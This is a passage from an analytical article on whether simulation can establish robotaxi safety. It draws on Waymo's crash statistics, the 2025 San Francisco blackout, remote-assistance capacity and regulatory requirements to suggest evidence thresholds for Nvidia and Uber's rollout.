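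Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares this to learning lottery odds from a million tickets, which will almost certainly not include a grand prize. Koopman also notes that a new situation can consist entirely of familiar things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A system could train on thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs and still not learn the difference.

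Developers can estimate how much they are missing. A method from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the kinds of event that have turned up exactly once:

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

The fraction of a fleet's future unusual events that will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds recorded only once divided by the total number of unusual events recorded. With 10,000 events and 400 such kinds, that is about 4%. This estimate is a better indicator of coverage than the number of simulated variations, because variations of a known event don't change it. But it doesn't measure how dangerous the new events will be, and it holds only while the fleet keeps driving in the same places, so the count has to start again in a new city.

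Finding a new situation doesn't always mean the developer can train the car to handle it. Koopman cites a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and suspects that end-to-end networks make bad behavior hard to remove. A simulator can at least show whether the behavior still occurs in the scenes the developer has.

### Questions that simulation answers well

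Several of the most useful questions don't require a complete list of situations:

- Has a new version broken something that used to work? The developer can rerun thousands of old scenes overnight.
- Can the car handle a hazard that engineers already know about, such as a van door opening at different speeds and distances?
- Which of two versions does better on the same scenes?
- Would the car have avoided a crash that really happened?

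In a published study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software in simulation. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat some deadly human mistakes, such as speeding. But a sample of human crashes can't include crashes that only a robotaxi would have, so replaying them can't show the net effect on deaths.

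Other risks arise mostly outside the simulated street. A simulator can show how a car drives after a mechanic remounts a camera at the wrong angle, but not how often mechanics make that mistake or whether anyone notices. Similarly, a simulation can include the response times of the people who help the cars remotely, but developers must first measure those times in drills.

### The San Francisco blackout

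On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on as traffic signals went dark, and the company halted service until the next day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm, according to a passage from the company's post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) quoted by Stanford CIS. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The first signals failed around noon without causing the fleet much trouble, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and cars waited in the road for answers. *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the delays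 to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

A calculation with invented figures, not Waymo's, shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 800 robotaxis are on the road, each reaches a dark signal every two minutes of driving, and the remote workers can answer 60 requests a minute. If the cars ask for help at one signal in ten, 40 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If they ask at half the signals, 200 arrive. Cars then pile up until only 240 are moving, because that many produce the 60 requests a minute that the workers can handle. The other 560 are stopped in the street, each waiting about nine minutes for an answer. In both cases, a car would pass a simulation that included only that car, one dark junction and an instant answer from the remote worker.

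Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also affected mobile networks. Remote help may therefore be weakest when the cars need it most. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have to free them in a particular order. A simulator that treats each robotaxi as the only one on the road can't reproduce this kind of blockage.

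Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the failure during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as it began. This fits Waymo's account fairly well. In a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Waymo had planned for a single blacked-out junction, but not for hundreds of cars sending queries at once.

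When Hawkins asked about the blackout, Wu replied that Nvidia already runs similar cases in its simulators. Hawkins reports that Nvidia recreates Waymo's incidents and trains its system to respond without blocking junctions. This is a sensible use of simulation, and a driving model that rarely needs help would reduce the queue for remote help. But it only addresses how each car drives. A 20-second NuRec scene with one ego vehicle contains no remote workers, no failing phone network and no second robotaxi requesting the same help. Wu didn't describe a simulation of the whole fleet, though Nvidia could build one. It would need street maps and a model of the remote workers more than realistic images.

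In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida argues that developers need more than today's simulated copies of the world offer, and discusses mock emergency drills. A simple drill could have 100 parked robotaxis request help in the same minute. It would test the staff, software and phone lines together at little cost.

### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo has the strongest evidence from real roads. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

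| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The figure in the first row is based on few crashes. Waymo says it had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Because a count of 3 is so small, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still very large. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes with injuries, at 48%. In many of those, another driver probably hit the robotaxi from behind.

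The total is close to the 272 million miles in the calculation above, but that calculation assumed no deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category and says it has not yet driven enough miles to judge them.

Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers used the same approach over fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their results. Over 7.1 million miles, the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than for humans, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. A later paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), insurance claims for injuries over 25.3 million miles were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for people in recent cars. The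 comparison with recent cars removes much of the advantage of having a new car.

The best outside check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, a 68% reduction. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as its own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

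The comparison excludes motorways and doesn't adjust the human figures for time of day, and Waymo's cities have little snow. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows an improvement on current traffic but doesn't show that robotaxis are safer than a careful driver. Crash statistics also leave out incidents in which a robotaxi blocks a junction or delays an ambulance without hitting anything.

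This evidence shows that a robotaxi can be much safer than the average driver in some cities, which wasn't clear when Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper. It doesn't directly apply to Nvidia, whose software and sensors are different.

### Can simulated miles replace real ones?

Hawkins contrasts Nvidia's lack of road experience with Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles at the time and Tesla's 8.5 billion miles with a driver supervising. Wu replied, "The big infrastructure play is really simulation." In the longer term, Wu wants a model that can learn from a rule book and 20 hours of driving data, as a teenager does.

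A good argument for Nvidia's side is that every developer, including Waymo, has to put its first driverless car on the road before it has any driverless miles. Ordinary driving is also an inefficient way to learn about cyclists behind vans. The comparison with a teenager is weaker, because a learner has many years of experience with people and objects, and new drivers still crash more than experienced ones. Wu concedes that experience matters. Huang made a more important concession while riding in one of the cars, saying of Alpamayo that "we don't know what it can't do". He gave this as the reason for the conventional stack beside it, but it is also a reason to doubt that Nvidia's list of simulated situations is complete.

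Waymo also relies heavily on simulation, but it checks its release decisions against the cars' later crash record. It evaluates each new release against its own acceptance criteria before the cars get it. One test compares the software with a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the hazard, a stricter standard than the average driver. If the simulator had been badly wrong about injuries, the crash record would probably have shown it by now. Nvidia has no comparable check on its simulator yet.

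Koopman objects to the belief that enough data, real or simulated, will eventually cover everything, not to simulation itself. In Koopman's view, today's robotaxis work because people help them remotely, and this is safe only if the car requests help when it needs it, the helper understands the scene and has time to act, and the company limits the helper's mistakes. The first condition is difficult to meet because neural networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may not request help when it should.

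Koopman thinks robotaxis are "easily a decade" from catching enough rare situations to make the remaining risk acceptable. That estimate seems too pessimistic if the standard is injuries per mile, where Waymo already does far better than human drivers. It is more convincing for cars with no remote help, because Waymo achieved its record with that help. Waymo's record is still too short to settle the question for deaths and city-wide emergencies.

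### What regulators ask for

Uber plans to start in Los Angeles and San Francisco, so California's rules matter most. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. For deployment, the DMV requires a company to define where its cars can operate, certify that they are safe there, and provide a summary of its tests. Simulation can be part of that evidence, but there is no simulated driving test that the cars must pass.

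The DMV proposed stricter rules in April 2025, including a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. The mileage requirement is a useful check that the car works at all, but it provides little evidence about crashes. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury only shows that the injury rate is below 60 per million miles, which is about nine times the human rate in San Francisco.

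A California law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026 also lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its robotaxis out of an area. The company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal, goes further and says that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

Federal rules are looser. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards that cover things like brakes and airbags but include no general test of self-driving software. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, and companies must report certain crashes but not how many miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for anyone else. Outsiders won't be able to calculate them for Nvidia and Uber unless those companies publish their mileage too.

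In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval before it sells a vehicle. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles accepts simulation as part of the evidence if the manufacturer shows that its simulator is credible. The manufacturer has to document the simulator's versions, assumptions and limits, check the software for errors, compare its results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. A manufacturer using NuRec would have to repeat at least part of this work when a new version changes the scenes. Once a vehicle is approved, whether Uber can run a taxi service with it depends on national and local rules.

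The EU regulation also mentions an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing on the road that a system meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death, or 82 years for 100 cars driving ten hours a day. Manufacturers therefore have to combine simulation with other evidence.

In January 2026, a UN working party agreed the text of a global regulation on automated driving that takes a similar approach. It combines a safety case and an audit of the company's safety management with track tests, road tests, monitoring after launch and a credibility assessment for simulators. This is more demanding than counting simulated miles, because miles driven in an unvalidated simulator do not count.

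UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Koopman led the original drafting. The standard includes many subjects that simulation tends to leave out, such as maintenance, remote support and data from cars in service. It doesn't set a minimum mileage or a maximum crash rate, so two companies could both follow it and reach very different levels of safety. The quality of the argument and the independence of its reviewers therefore matter a great deal. A Halos inspection would cover only part of a safety case.

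### Evidence for each phase of the Uber rollout

Nvidia and Uber have not published the criteria for moving a city from one phase to the next. The table lists suggested requirements for each phase, assuming a person is in charge during the first two.

| Phase | Evidence from simulation | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | None needed for safety if a person drives | Trained drivers, calibrated sensors |
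| Operator-led launch | No serious failures on known hazards, tests of late takeovers | Track tests, operators who stay alert |
| Driverless service | Results on unseen local scenes, replays of every takeover, injected faults | Local road record, remote-help drills, an independently reviewed safety case |

Data collection should produce training clips, but it is also the best time to measure how often each situation occurs in the city and to count how many kinds of unusual event have appeared only once. If new kinds are still appearing quickly, the city isn't ready for robotaxis. Nvidia could also set aside some recordings for later tests.

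**The operator-led phase** puts the public at risk, even with a person on board. IIHS warns that supervising automation is monotonous and can cause people's attention to lapse. Focal News notes that Uber's first self-driving programme ended in a fatal crash. The safety operator in that car was looking at a phone when it crashed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The developer therefore needs evidence from track tests with real people that operators can take over in time.

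The crash record from this phase reflects the combined performance of the car and the operator. To estimate how the car would do alone, engineers can replay each takeover in simulation without the operator's action. If the operator braked for a cyclist, the replay may show that the software would have braked half a second later and stopped in time, or that it would not have stopped. These replays are among the programme's most valuable tests, but as in other closed-loop tests, their results depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

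Before going driverless, the developer needs to test what will replace the operator, including the backup for a failed Thor chip, the car's response to police and firefighters, and whether there are enough remote workers to handle a blackout. The first driverless trips can run without members of the public on board, as in the Lucid and Nuro tests that Moon reported.

After that, the road record can begin to replace simulation, starting with common outcomes. For each outcome, the next table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a single occurrence to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the human rate. The human rates come from Waymo's human benchmarks and the national death rate, and the times assume 100 cars that each drive 150 miles a day.

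| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.45 million | 1 month |
| Any injury, Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.2 million | 2½ months |
| Serious injury or death, San Francisco | 0.39 | 7.7 million | 1.4 years |
| Serious injury or death, Los Angeles | 0.15 | 20 million | 3.7 years |
| Death, US average | 0.0102 | 294 million | 54 years |

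A real fleet will be in some injury crashes, if only because other drivers hit it. With five such crashes, the Los Angeles fleet would need to drive 4.2 million miles, which would take about nine months. It is realistic to require this much evidence before the fleet there grows to thousands of cars. Waymo's record in Atlanta shows that a company can gather this much in a new city. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) included Atlanta in its comparisons for the first time with data up to March 2026, and by June, after 8.6 million miles there, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 87% below the human benchmark.

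The schedule for the other 26 cities is harder to justify. If they all go driverless in 2028, none will have much local evidence about serious injuries, and the case for safety will rest mostly on simulation and on data from Los Angeles and San Francisco. That may be reasonable for a city with similar roads and weather, but for one with trams, snow or traffic on the left, Nvidia would first need paired real and simulated drives from local streets.

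A staggered launch would help because Nvidia could apply what it learned in earlier cities to later ones. With 100 cars in each of 28 cities, the fleet would drive 294 million miles in just under two years. If nobody died and the software didn't change too much, Nvidia would have its first statistical evidence that its robotaxis are no deadlier than human drivers.
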